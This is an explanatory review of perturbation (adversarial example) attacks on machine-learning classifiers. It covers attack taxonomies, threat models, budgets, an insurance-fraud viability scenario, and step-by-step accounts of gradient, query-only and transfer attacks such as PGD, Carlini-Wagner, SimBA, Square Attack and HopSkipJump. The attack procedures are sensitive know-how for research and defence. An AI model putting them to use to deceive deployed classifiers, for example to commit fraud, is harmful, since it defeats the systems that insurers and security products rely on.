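# Perturbation attacks on machine-learning classifiers: how they work and how far they are usable in practice

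## What a perturbation attack is and what would make it usable

A perturbation attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model return the answer an attacker wants. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue compiled at Microsoft and Harvard, gives an example from medical imaging in which researchers added noise to an X-ray image and the model's prediction went from "normal" to "abnormal". The attacker changes only the image, not the model, its training data or the computer it runs on.

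The X-ray model is a classifier, a trained model that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. It normally computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. A query is one input submitted to the model, together with the answer it returns. The answer may include the scores or only the top-scoring class.

To a classifier, an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of a million numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of a million dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores are equal, with "normal" on one side and "abnormal" on the other. A perturbation attack moves a point a short distance across this boundary, usually after calculating which pixels shift the scores most.

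### Why the attack breaks no access rule

The Microsoft and Harvard catalogue defines a perturbation attack as one in which the attacker "stealthily modifies the query to get a desired response". This definition covers more than classifiers. The catalogue's other examples are a translation system, where changing a few characters can suppress a word in the output, and a speech-to-text system that transcribes a nearly identical recording as completely different text.

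The catalogue lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack and records whether each violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorization. Siva Kumar and colleagues judge that perturbation attacks do not. In a fuller version of the table, they explain that an attacker who can only send queries needs no special privileges, prepares the change offline, and then submits the altered image as a legitimate user would submit any other. They are somewhat hesitant about this ("Technologically, it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system"), and their judgment concerns technical access, not whether the act is lawful. Because the attacker is already authorized, passwords and permissions, which are meant to keep unauthorized people out, don't prevent the attack.

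Poisoning, model stealing and adversarial objects in the physical world also get a "no" in the catalogue, but they are different attacks. Poisoning happens earlier, during training, so that the finished model is itself faulty. In the catalogue's example, researchers put malicious records into a medical data set at a rate of 8%, and the model's recommended dose of the anticoagulant warfarin changed by about 75% for half of the patients. Model stealing is an attempt to copy the model, not to get a wrong answer out of it. Researchers needed 1,150 queries and no more than ten minutes to recover a credit-risk model from the machine-learning service BigML. (A copy like that can later help with a perturbation attack, because the attacker can experiment on it in private.)

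Adversarial objects, such as printed eyewear that defeats face recognition, are more closely related to perturbation attacks. The attacker has the same aim as with the X-ray but controls a physical object that a camera records, not the file that the model receives.

The catalogue's remaining "yes" answers are for attacks in which someone abuses a trusted position or breaks something: a malicious provider recovers a customer's training data or plants a backdoor, a person tampers with a model on its way to the user, or an intruder exploits an ordinary software bug.

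### Evasion in the NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes perturbation attacks as a form of evasion. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It sorts attacks on predictive systems by what the attacker damages: the system's availability, its integrity (whether it gives the answers it should) or the privacy of its data and design. Evasion is an attack on the integrity of a deployed system by someone who controls its inputs. Poisoning can also damage integrity, but it requires some control over training.

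The idea is older than today's neural networks, and Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. Their glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment time. That definition doesn't require the modification to be small, although they note elsewhere that a minimal one is often enough.

Evidence that criminals evade classifiers is not yet evidence that they use perturbation attacks. Under "evasion attacks in the real world", for example, Vassilev and colleagues include people who wore masks or wigs to get past an identity check based on face recognition. This is evasion, but a wig is a large, visible change that has little in common with faint noise on an X-ray.

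On November 9, 2026, NIST published a draft of the next edition, numbered SP 2400-102 E2026, and asked for comments by December 18. Hamin and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) still lists evasion among its keywords, which are identical to those of the 2025 edition, but neither its abstract nor NIST's announcement mentions evasion. In the announcement, NIST (2026) instead described the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf by, for example, browsing the web or running commands, and pointed readers to a new index of such attacks.

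Classifiers still matter. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues described most industrial applications as predictive. The draft is better evidence of where security specialists now expect new problems than of how exposed the older systems are.

### Threat models and perturbation budgets

Any claim that an attack "works" depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows, can do and wants to achieve. A threat model is a statement of those assumptions.

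In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. Vassilev and colleagues take this to include the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose for training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers the model learned in training).

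Siva Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, class an attack as white-box even if the attacker knows only the algorithm, so the same experiment can have different labels in the two taxonomies. They class the X-ray case as black-box.

Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box setting makes very strong assumptions, but they defend it as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary. They call black-box attacks the most practical kind because those need only the interfaces that a system already offers its users. So a successful white-box attack shows that a system has a weakness, but an outsider may not be able to find it.

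Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, while a targeted attack seeks a particular one. With only two classes, as in the X-ray example, the two are the same. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Microsoft's security reviews, rates attacks that force a chosen label as "critical" and random misclassification as "important", one step lower. It compares the critical attacks to remote elevation of privilege, in which an outsider gains control of a computer, because the attacker now controls the model.

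That comparison seems too strong in general. The attacker controls one answer, and how useful that is depends on what happens to the answer next.

The standard formal definition is short. Let x be the original input, f(x) the class that the classifier returns for it, and d the change. An untargeted attack is a d for which

‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For a targeted attack, the second condition becomes f(x + d) = t, where t is the class the attacker wants.

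"Size" can mean several things, and researchers commonly use one of these measures:

- The greatest change to any single element, max |dᵢ|, which they write as l∞. A budget of 2 lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than 2 levels of brightness.
- The Euclidean length, √(d₁² + d₂² + …), written l2. This is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to many dimensions.
- The number of elements changed, written l0, whatever the amount of each change.

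The choice matters a good deal. For example, in the X-ray of a million pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, we can compare a faint change across the whole image with a strong change to one small square.

| Change | Greatest change | Euclidean length | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 2 levels | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A 20-by-20 square shifts by 100 levels | 100 | 2,000 | 400 |

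The two changes have the same Euclidean length, but a radiologist would probably miss the first and would almost certainly notice the second. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 2 levels per pixel may still fail on the square, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies both the measure and the budget.

All three measures are substitutes for checking that the input is still what it was, which is harder to define. They are tolerable for images but can fail badly elsewhere, because changing one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence and changing one byte may stop a program from running. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods borrowed from images often yield infeasible examples in network security, where the parts of an input depend on one another. Requirements that the altered input still be a valid object of its kind, such as a file that opens, are called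 problem-space constraints.

The budget is also a rule that researchers set for themselves. A fraudster who can get the same answer with a large, conspicuous change has no reason to stay below e, unless somebody is going to look at the input. The formula also leaves out a variant listed by Marshall and colleagues, in which the attacker only lowers the model's confidence in the correct class, so f(x + d) = f(x). If the surrounding system acts only on high scores, a lower score can be enough to change what it does.

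### Five conditions for operational viability

A change can satisfy the formula and still be useless. An attack is operationally viable if an attacker with realistic access and resources can use it to achieve a real goal with no more money or effort than other methods would take.

Suppose that the owner of a clinic wants an insurer to pay for treatments that patients don't need, and that the insurer runs every submitted X-ray through a classifier before it pays. The owner's plan is to add noise to normal scans. For it to succeed, five conditions have to hold:

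1. The attacker has enough access. The owner must be able to inspect the insurer's model, send it enough test queries, or find a similar model on which to prepare the noise.
2. The change survives to the model. If the insurer's software shrinks or compresses each image on arrival, the noise must still work afterwards.
3. The system fails when the model fails. If a radiologist looks at every scan that the model marks as abnormal, a wrong answer from the model buys the owner nothing.
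4. The cost is below that of the alternatives. The owner could also submit another patient's abnormal scan, which takes no mathematics.
5. The aim is worth the effort. The payments must exceed what the work costs and justify the risk of prosecution.

The attack fails if any one of the five conditions is not met. The conditions also affect one another. If the owner makes the noise stronger so that it survives compression, a radiologist is more likely to see it. If the insurer limits the number of queries, the owner needs more time or a better substitute model, and using the stolen scan becomes more attractive by comparison. Which conditions hold will also differ between targets, so a single verdict is unlikely to apply to all deployed classifiers.

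Published experiments cover these conditions unevenly. Researchers who run white-box experiments on stored images assume the first condition is met and often don't test the others. This is one reason the large number of papers on adversarial machine learning (more than 11,354 from 2021 to July 2024, by Vassilev and colleagues' count) can't settle how usable the attacks are.

Studies that start from the attacker's position have reached more sceptical conclusions. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the policy institute RAND (2022) studied attacks that would hide objects from the US Department of Defense's AI systems. They found many, though not all, of these attacks operationally infeasible because the attacker would need to know too much and would have no practical way to deliver the change, which are failures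 of the first two conditions. They also pointed to proven ways of hiding things without an adversarial attack, which bears on the fourth condition. Their finding is limited to a military setting where the defender can keep the model secret. An online service that answers anyone's queries is an easier target in that respect.

According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a review of threats to AI systems, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker has cyber access. An intruder already inside the insurer's network can change the model's output or approve the payment directly, and so has no need for a perturbation. The clinic owner can only use the upload form, so a perturbation attack is attractive only if it works better than the other tricks possible through that form,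 such as the stolen scan.

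## How small changes flip a classifier's answer

A tiny change to each of a hundred thousand pixel values can add up to a large change in a classifier's score, provided that every change pushes the score in the same direction. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the products:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose that it answers "normal" if the score is above zero and "abnormal" if it is below.

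### The arithmetic of a linear score

An attacker who wants the answer "abnormal" has to lower the score and may change each value by at most e. The best plan is to lower every value that has a positive weight by e and raise every value that has a negative weight by e (in symbols, d = −e·sign(w)). Each product then falls by e·|wᵢ|, and the whole score falls by

e·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other change within the budget does better, because each value affects only its own product.

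Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Let these run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. A change of 1/255 is one brightness level, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If the attack changes every number by this much, it moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9.

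How much a change of 5.9 matters depends on how the classifier uses the score. With the common conversion to a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), a score of 2.94 gives a 95% probability of "normal". The attack lowers the score to −2.96, which gives a probability of 5%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value goes up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. The attack produces a shift about 388 times as large as noise that looks much the same, so a classifier that is accurate on grainy pictures may still be easy to attack.

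Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this derivation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They note that the budget per pixel stays fixed as images get bigger, while the possible shift grows with the number of values. This holds only if the average weight doesn't shrink in proportion. The weights above are invented, but they also showed the effect in a trained linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% under attack. The budget was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, since these images have only 784 pixels, but people can still read the altered digits.

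### Why deep networks fail as well

A deep neural network passes its input through many layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a non-linear function to them. Before 2014, researchers suspected that this non-linearity caused adversarial examples and that these examples sat in small, unusual pockets of the input space.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse, that deep networks are too linear. Engineers prefer components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. One popular component, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the whole network is close to linear around a given image, the earlier arithmetic applies, with the gradient in place of the weights. (The gradient is the list of rates at which the model's error changes as each input value changes.)

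The evidence for the linear explanation is mixed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to an adversarial version of it, on two data sets. The score of the attacker's chosen class rose almost linearly along that line, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's basic assumption by computing the linear pieces that make up a network. It found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, and that the direction of the attack crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption.

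It does falsify the strict version. But a line made of many short segments can still be nearly straight overall, and an attacker only needs the slope to keep roughly the same direction for a short distance.

A more serious gap is that near-linearity doesn't explain why training produces such steep slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by adversarial training, which means including adversarial examples with their correct labels in the training data. The resistant network was larger but used the same kind of near-linear components, so what the network has learned must matter too.

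Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks learn patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. Their definitions cover the two-class case. Let y be +1 or −1 depending on the correct class, and let a feature g be any function that turns an input into a number.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the class.
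- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed d for every input, that is, if the average of min y·g(x + d) is above zero.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training minimizes error without distinguishing robust from non-robust features, so a classifier can learn to recognize cats by a faint texture that correlates with them as readily as by their ears.

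The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image was assigned a wrong class at random, altered slightly until a standard classifier gave that class, and relabelled to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a fresh classifier trained on it got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs right, where guessing would give 10%.

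In a harsher version, they picked the wrong class by a fixed rule, so that every cat, for example, was labelled "deer". Anything the new classifier learned from the visible animals would now lead it to wrong answers, yet it still got 43.7% right. It must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the two experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

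People may notice some of the patterns that classifiers use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image, and they did well above chance for most of the images tested. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible, robust ones, while others are artefacts of the data set.

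The feature explanation is also incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. An attacker can construct adversarial examples that contain no such features. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular trained network. When they repeated the relabelling experiments with adversarial bugs, the new classifiers scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

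Researchers estimated how common bugs are by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They counted an attack on the original as a bug if it barely changed the copies' average output. If "barely" means less than a tenth of the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes, about 40% of successful attacks with a budget of 3/255 were bugs, but only 0.2% of those with a budget of 8/255.

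An attacker can find bugs at smaller perturbation budgets, but they are fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to examples constructed to be bugs, about 86% returned to the correct class. Under the same treatment, about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong class.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of removing non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mostly contained robust features, and ordinary training on it gave a fairly resistant classifier. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a classifier trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained one kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues report that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) used this gap to suggest that robust features alone are not enough.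 They disagree because the successful attacks at 8/255 mostly exploited features, and they conclude that the classifier had again picked up non-robust features from the supposedly clean data.

A newer explanation is superposition. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so that activating one feature partly activates others. An attacker could then nudge many overlapping features so that their small side effects add up, much as the pixel changes do in a linear score. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a realistic image network, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition,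 which doesn't establish that superposition makes the network vulnerable.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that vulnerability to input changes of up to a tenth of the average input's size more than triples as superposition forms. It also cautions that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition is the source of this vulnerability. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), it is still an open question whether networks suppress the overlap between features or use it.

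Gorton and Lewis say there is no consensus on the basic mechanism, and that still seems right. These explanations are largely compatible, because near-linearity describes how small effects add up and the feature account describes what some of those effects are.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

An attacker with a copy of a network can find adversarial examples without knowing why the network is vulnerable. Finding one is an optimization problem, and the tools for solving it are the same ones developers use for training.

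During training, a developer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, computes the gradient of the loss for all 150,528 input values in one backward pass through the network.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest attack of this kind. For a small change d, the loss is approximately

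L(x + d, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇L(x, y)·d,

where y is the correct class and ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input. The last term is a linear score, with the gradient as its weights, so the best change within the budget is again a full step of e in the sign direction of each entry:

x' = x + e·sign(∇L(x, y)).

For a targeted attack, the attacker instead reduces the loss for the desired class t: x' = x − e·sign(∇L(x, t)). Either way, the attack takes one gradient computation. *ML Attack Models* (Lin, Dang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a change of up to 3 brightness levels that made a classifier label a previously recognized cat as a "bookcase" with 99.83% confidence.

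One big step works badly if the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + a·sign(∇L(xₖ, y))).

Here a is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the image to the allowed region. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, Π clips each pixel to its allowed range. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 with a limit of 3 and a step size of 2, the first step raises it to 102 and the second to 104, which Π clips to 103. A later step may lower it if the gradient has changed sign. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the allowed region and may repeat the procedure from several such points.

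The search could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different places, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture is based on experiments with two small-image data sets and doesn't cover attacks that ignore the gradient.

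Both methods fix the budget and maximize the damage. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest change that produces the wanted class. They minimize

‖d‖² + c·h(x + d), with h(x') = max(highest other score − score of t, −k).

The scores are the values the network computes just before converting them into probabilities. With k = 0, h is positive while another class scores higher than t, and becomes zero once t matches the highest score among the other classes. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes towards t, and c sets the balance between them. If c is too small, the search never leaves the original class, and if it is too large, the search reaches t quickly but changes the input more than necessary.

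Their procedure is as follows:

1. Write each new pixel value as ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over v. Every candidate is then a valid image without any clipping.
2. For a given c, take 10,000 gradient steps.
3. Raise or lower c by binary search, and repeat for 20 rounds in total.
4. Round each pixel to a whole brightness level. If this undoes the attack, change one pixel value at a time until it works again.

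That adds up to 200,000 gradient steps per image, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method. The extra steps make the attack more precise. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made the image classifier Inception v3 misclassify an image by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the same one-level change as in the linear example. They also succeeded on every image they tried against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

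The size of the changes an attack finds depends heavily on the formula used for h. Of the seven versions tested, the best gave changes about a third as large as the worst, which was the version earlier researchers had recommended most often. A failed attack may therefore show only that the attacker chose a poor formula.

### Bytes and words

An attacker can adjust a pixel value in small steps, but has to replace a byte in a program or a word in a message with one of a finite number of alternatives. For example, no word lies halfway between "invoice" and "receipt". The natural limit on such an attack is the number of bytes or words replaced.

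Greedy coordinate search handles this one edit at a time:

1. List the positions that the attacker may change and the permitted replacements for each. For a program file, these might be only the bytes that don't affect what the program does.
2. Estimate how much each replacement would help.
3. Make the best one.
4. Repeat until the answer changes or the budget runs out.

An attacker who has the model's weights can do the second step with little computation. Neural text classifiers first convert each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. If v is the embedding of the current word, v' that of a replacement, and G the gradient of the loss with respect to v, then the swap changes the loss by about G·(v' − v). One gradient computation is therefore enough to rank every replacement at every position. The ranking is rough because swapping a word is not a small change to the embedding, so it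 makes sense to run the model on the top-ranked replacements before choosing one. Without the weights, the attacker has to test each replacement with a query. A message with 50 replaceable words and 20 synonyms for each would take 1,000 queries per edit.

The same approach works on images when the attacker wants to change only a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner describe an earlier method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, that uses the gradient to find the pixels that most increase the target class's score while lowering the scores of the other classes. Their own version instead starts with a successful attack on the whole image, restores and freezes the pixels that contribute least, and attacks again with the rest.

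Greedy search can miss two edits that help only in combination, because neither looks useful alone. The saliency map attack reduces this problem by rating pixels in pairs. The problem doesn't arise when the score is linear, because the effects of the edits add up.

### Attacks that use only the model's answers

An outsider usually has no gradient. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one value slightly and seeing how far the score S moves:

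slope for value i ≈ (S(x + h·uᵢ) − S(x)) / h,

where uᵢ changes only value i and h is a small step. A complete estimate for a 224-by-224 colour image takes 150,529 queries, and the attacker would need a new one after every step. Practical versions accept a rougher estimate, for example by adding random noise patterns to the whole image and averaging the results.

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent attack that measures the slopes for a random sample of pixel values. The attack then blurs these slopes across the image, assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, and takes a step. It keeps the step only if the wanted class's score goes up. To choose which parts of the image to sample, the attacker uses a second model that they have trained for a similar task.

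But an attacker may not need slopes. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents SimBA, a method that takes under 20 lines of code. The attacker picks a random direction and adds a small step of size s in that direction to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, moves on to another direction. The directions are all at right angles to one another, so the steps never cancel, and after T steps the Euclidean length of the change is at most s·√T. With the paper's step of 0.2, 400 steps give a length of at most 4.

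This works because a change in almost any direction, or its opposite, lowers the correct class's probability. When Guo and colleagues sampled smooth, wave-like patterns, either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered that probability in 98% of cases, compared with 73% for single pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, SimBA needed an average of 1,665 queries with single pixels and 1,283 with smooth patterns. The medians were lower, at 944 and 582, because a few difficult images used a large share of the queries.

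*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes larger changes at each step. It starts by covering the image with one-pixel-wide vertical stripes that use the whole budget. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel in it to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and keeps the result if the correct class's lead over its nearest rival shrinks. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds.

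Squares work well because many image networks scan a picture with small square filters, and a square patch completely fills more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. In a test on ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average when it changed squares with one sign per colour, and 401 when it changed the same number of randomly chosen pixels, each with its own sign. With squares, the averages on two other networks were 197 and 31. For one of them, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded.

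Ignoring the gradient can be an advantage. Some networks have gradients that don't lead towards adversarial examples even though such examples exist nearby, which is called gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, allowing changes of up to 2.5 in Euclidean distance, a different measure from the one used in its training. The network still classified 36.0% of images correctly after projected gradient descent with 100 restarts, but only 2.4% after one run of the Square Attack.

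If the model returns only a label, the attacker learns little from most queries, because small changes far from the decision boundary don't change the label. In the Boundary Attack of 2017, the attacker therefore starts with an image the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and moves it along the boundary towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) follows the same plan but estimates which way the boundary faces. With the details that *PopSkipJump* (2021) and *Back in Black* (2021) set out, one round goes like this:

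1. Find the boundary. Query the midpoint between the original image and the current wrong-answer image, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten queries narrow its position to about a thousandth of the starting distance.
2. Estimate its direction. From the boundary point b, send many slightly altered copies b + r·uⱼ, where r is a small distance and each uⱼ is a random direction. Record qⱼ = +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. The sum of (qⱼ − q̄)·uⱼ, where q̄ is the average of the qⱼ, points roughly straight into the wrong-answer region.
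3. Step in that direction, shortening the step if necessary so that the answer stays wrong. Then return to the first step.

Stepping away from the boundary and then searching back towards the original image moves the point along the boundary to a spot closer to the original. At the closest spot, the line from the original to the point meets the boundary at a right angle, and moving further along the boundary doesn't help. The number of altered copies used in each round grows with the square root of the number of rounds so far, so later rounds need more queries. *Back in Black* reports that this method does better than the Boundary Attack when both use the same number of queries.

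### Why an attack on one model works on another

The attacker can also avoid querying the real model until the end. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model for a similar task, computes an adversarial example on it with any of the gradient methods, and submits the result to the real model. This can work because many adversarial examples fool several models, including ones with different designs and training data.

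The linear example shows that an attack can transfer between models that have little in common. Suppose the attacker knows only the substitute's weights, and 60% of them have the same sign as the real model's. The attack then pushes 60% of the values the right way and 40% the wrong way, which leaves 20% of the full shift, or about 1.2 instead of 5.9. That is still almost 80 times the effect of random noise. To get the full effect, the attacker needs a budget five times as large, which suggests why transfer attacks tend to need larger changes than direct ones.

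Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the signs agree because models trained for the same task learn similar weights when they generalize from the data. They computed adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the mistakes that transfer between models.

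The feature explanation also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If two models have picked up the same faint but predictive pattern, altering that pattern fools both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on images perturbed against a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule described earlier. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Adversarial bugs hardly transfer, which is how Crawford and colleagues identify them, and they become rare as the budget grows. An attacker who depends on transfer should therefore use a larger budget than the minimum.

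Raising k in Carlini and Wagner's formula makes the wanted class score clearly higher than any other on the substitute model, which leaves some room for differences between that model and the target. They used such high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from an undefended network to a distilled one.

Panebianco and colleagues describe transfer attacks as less effective than attacks that query the real model, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that training a substitute model takes a lot of computing power for a task as large as ImageNet. Using a suitable public model avoids most of that computation.

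### What each method needs

The query counts below are averages for untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. They come from experiments published between 2017 and 2019, so they may not be the fewest possible now. Two of the figures come from a comparison by Guo and colleagues, who took the Boundary Attack figure from another group's reproduction and ran the slope-estimating attack themselves. Real services may limit or charge for queries.

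The Square Attack's lead over SimBA is smaller than it looks, because the Square Attack was allowed larger changes. It could change each value by up to 0.05, which allows a Euclidean length of about 19 on a 224-by-224 image, while SimBA's changes averaged about 4. When Andriushchenko and colleagues set a Euclidean limit of 5 for both attacks on ResNet-50, the Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA with smooth patterns averaged 563, on images where every attack in the comparison succeeded.

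| Method | Year | What the attacker needs | Queries to the real model per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 2014 | Weights | None to prepare; one gradient computation |
| Carlini and Wagner's minimum-change attack | 2016 | Weights | None to prepare; up to 200,000 gradient steps |
| Projected gradient descent | 2017 | Weights | None to prepare; repeated gradient steps |
| Greedy coordinate search | 2016 (saliency map attack) | Weights, or scores | None to prepare with weights; one per candidate edit with scores |
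| Slope estimation from scores | 2018 | Scores | Tens of thousands (28,174) |
| SimBA | 2019 | Scores | About a thousand (1,283 to 1,665) |
| Square Attack | 2019 | Scores | Tens to hundreds (31 to 197) |
| Boundary Attack | 2017 | Labels | About a hundred thousand (123,407) |
| HopSkipJump | 2019 | Labels | No fixed number; more queries give a smaller change |
| Transfer from a substitute | 2013 | Similar data or a similar model | None to prepare |

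## The case that deployed classifiers are exposed

Security researchers who think deployed classifiers are exposed argue first that an attacker needs only permission to submit an input and doesn't have to break into the system. HopSkipJump needs only the label that an online service returns for each upload, and a transfer attack doesn't need even that. These researchers add that machine learning in general is vulnerable to such attacks, that more than a decade of work hasn't removed the weakness, and that many products now contain classifiers their users never see.

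The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes notes on software flaws with US government funding, warned of a flaw in an antivirus product in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Spring and Householder, who wrote the note, considered the flaw an instance of a broader category of weaknesses in machine learning, so they wrote, "we do not expect an easy solution". They told developers of security products that machine learning "will remain vulnerable to attacker manipulation".

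Opponents of this view don't dispute that the problem remains unsolved. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies can manage without robust models, but they concede "our lack of success in building models robust to this concern". Carlini and Wagner's success against defensive distillation fits a common pattern, in which a defence stops the attacks its designers tried but fails against a later one. *GreedyPixel* (2025) tested a black-box attack against three adversarially trained networks, a method that cleans images before classification, and a detector of adversarial examples. With 20,000 queries, the attack succeeded about as often as rival attacks or more often, and the detector caught it no more often than it caught them.

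This argument rests on the lack of a general cure, and it supports less than it may seem to. Adversarial training reduces the weakness without removing it, and a particular service may still be able to make attacks slow, expensive or unreliable.

The claim about unseen models is easier to support. BlackBerry (2019), which owned the antivirus product in CERT/CC's warning, described machine learning as "nearly universally adopted by security vendors". Few companies seem prepared for attacks on machine learning. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only 6 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

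### Early attacks on prediction services

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) describe their work in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* as the first practical demonstration that an attacker can target a remote neural network without knowing anything about its internals or training data. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a service that trained a network on a customer's data but didn't let the customer inspect the network. They then attacked the network using only the labels it returned.

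The researchers trained a substitute model on MetaMind's answers. They started with 150 digits, generated more images from these, and had MetaMind label them all. The substitute read digits with only 81.20% accuracy, compared with 94.97% for MetaMind's network, but MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed using the substitute. When the researchers instead started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was still 78.72%, so they didn't need images from the original data set. The trackpad version used 6,400 labelled images.

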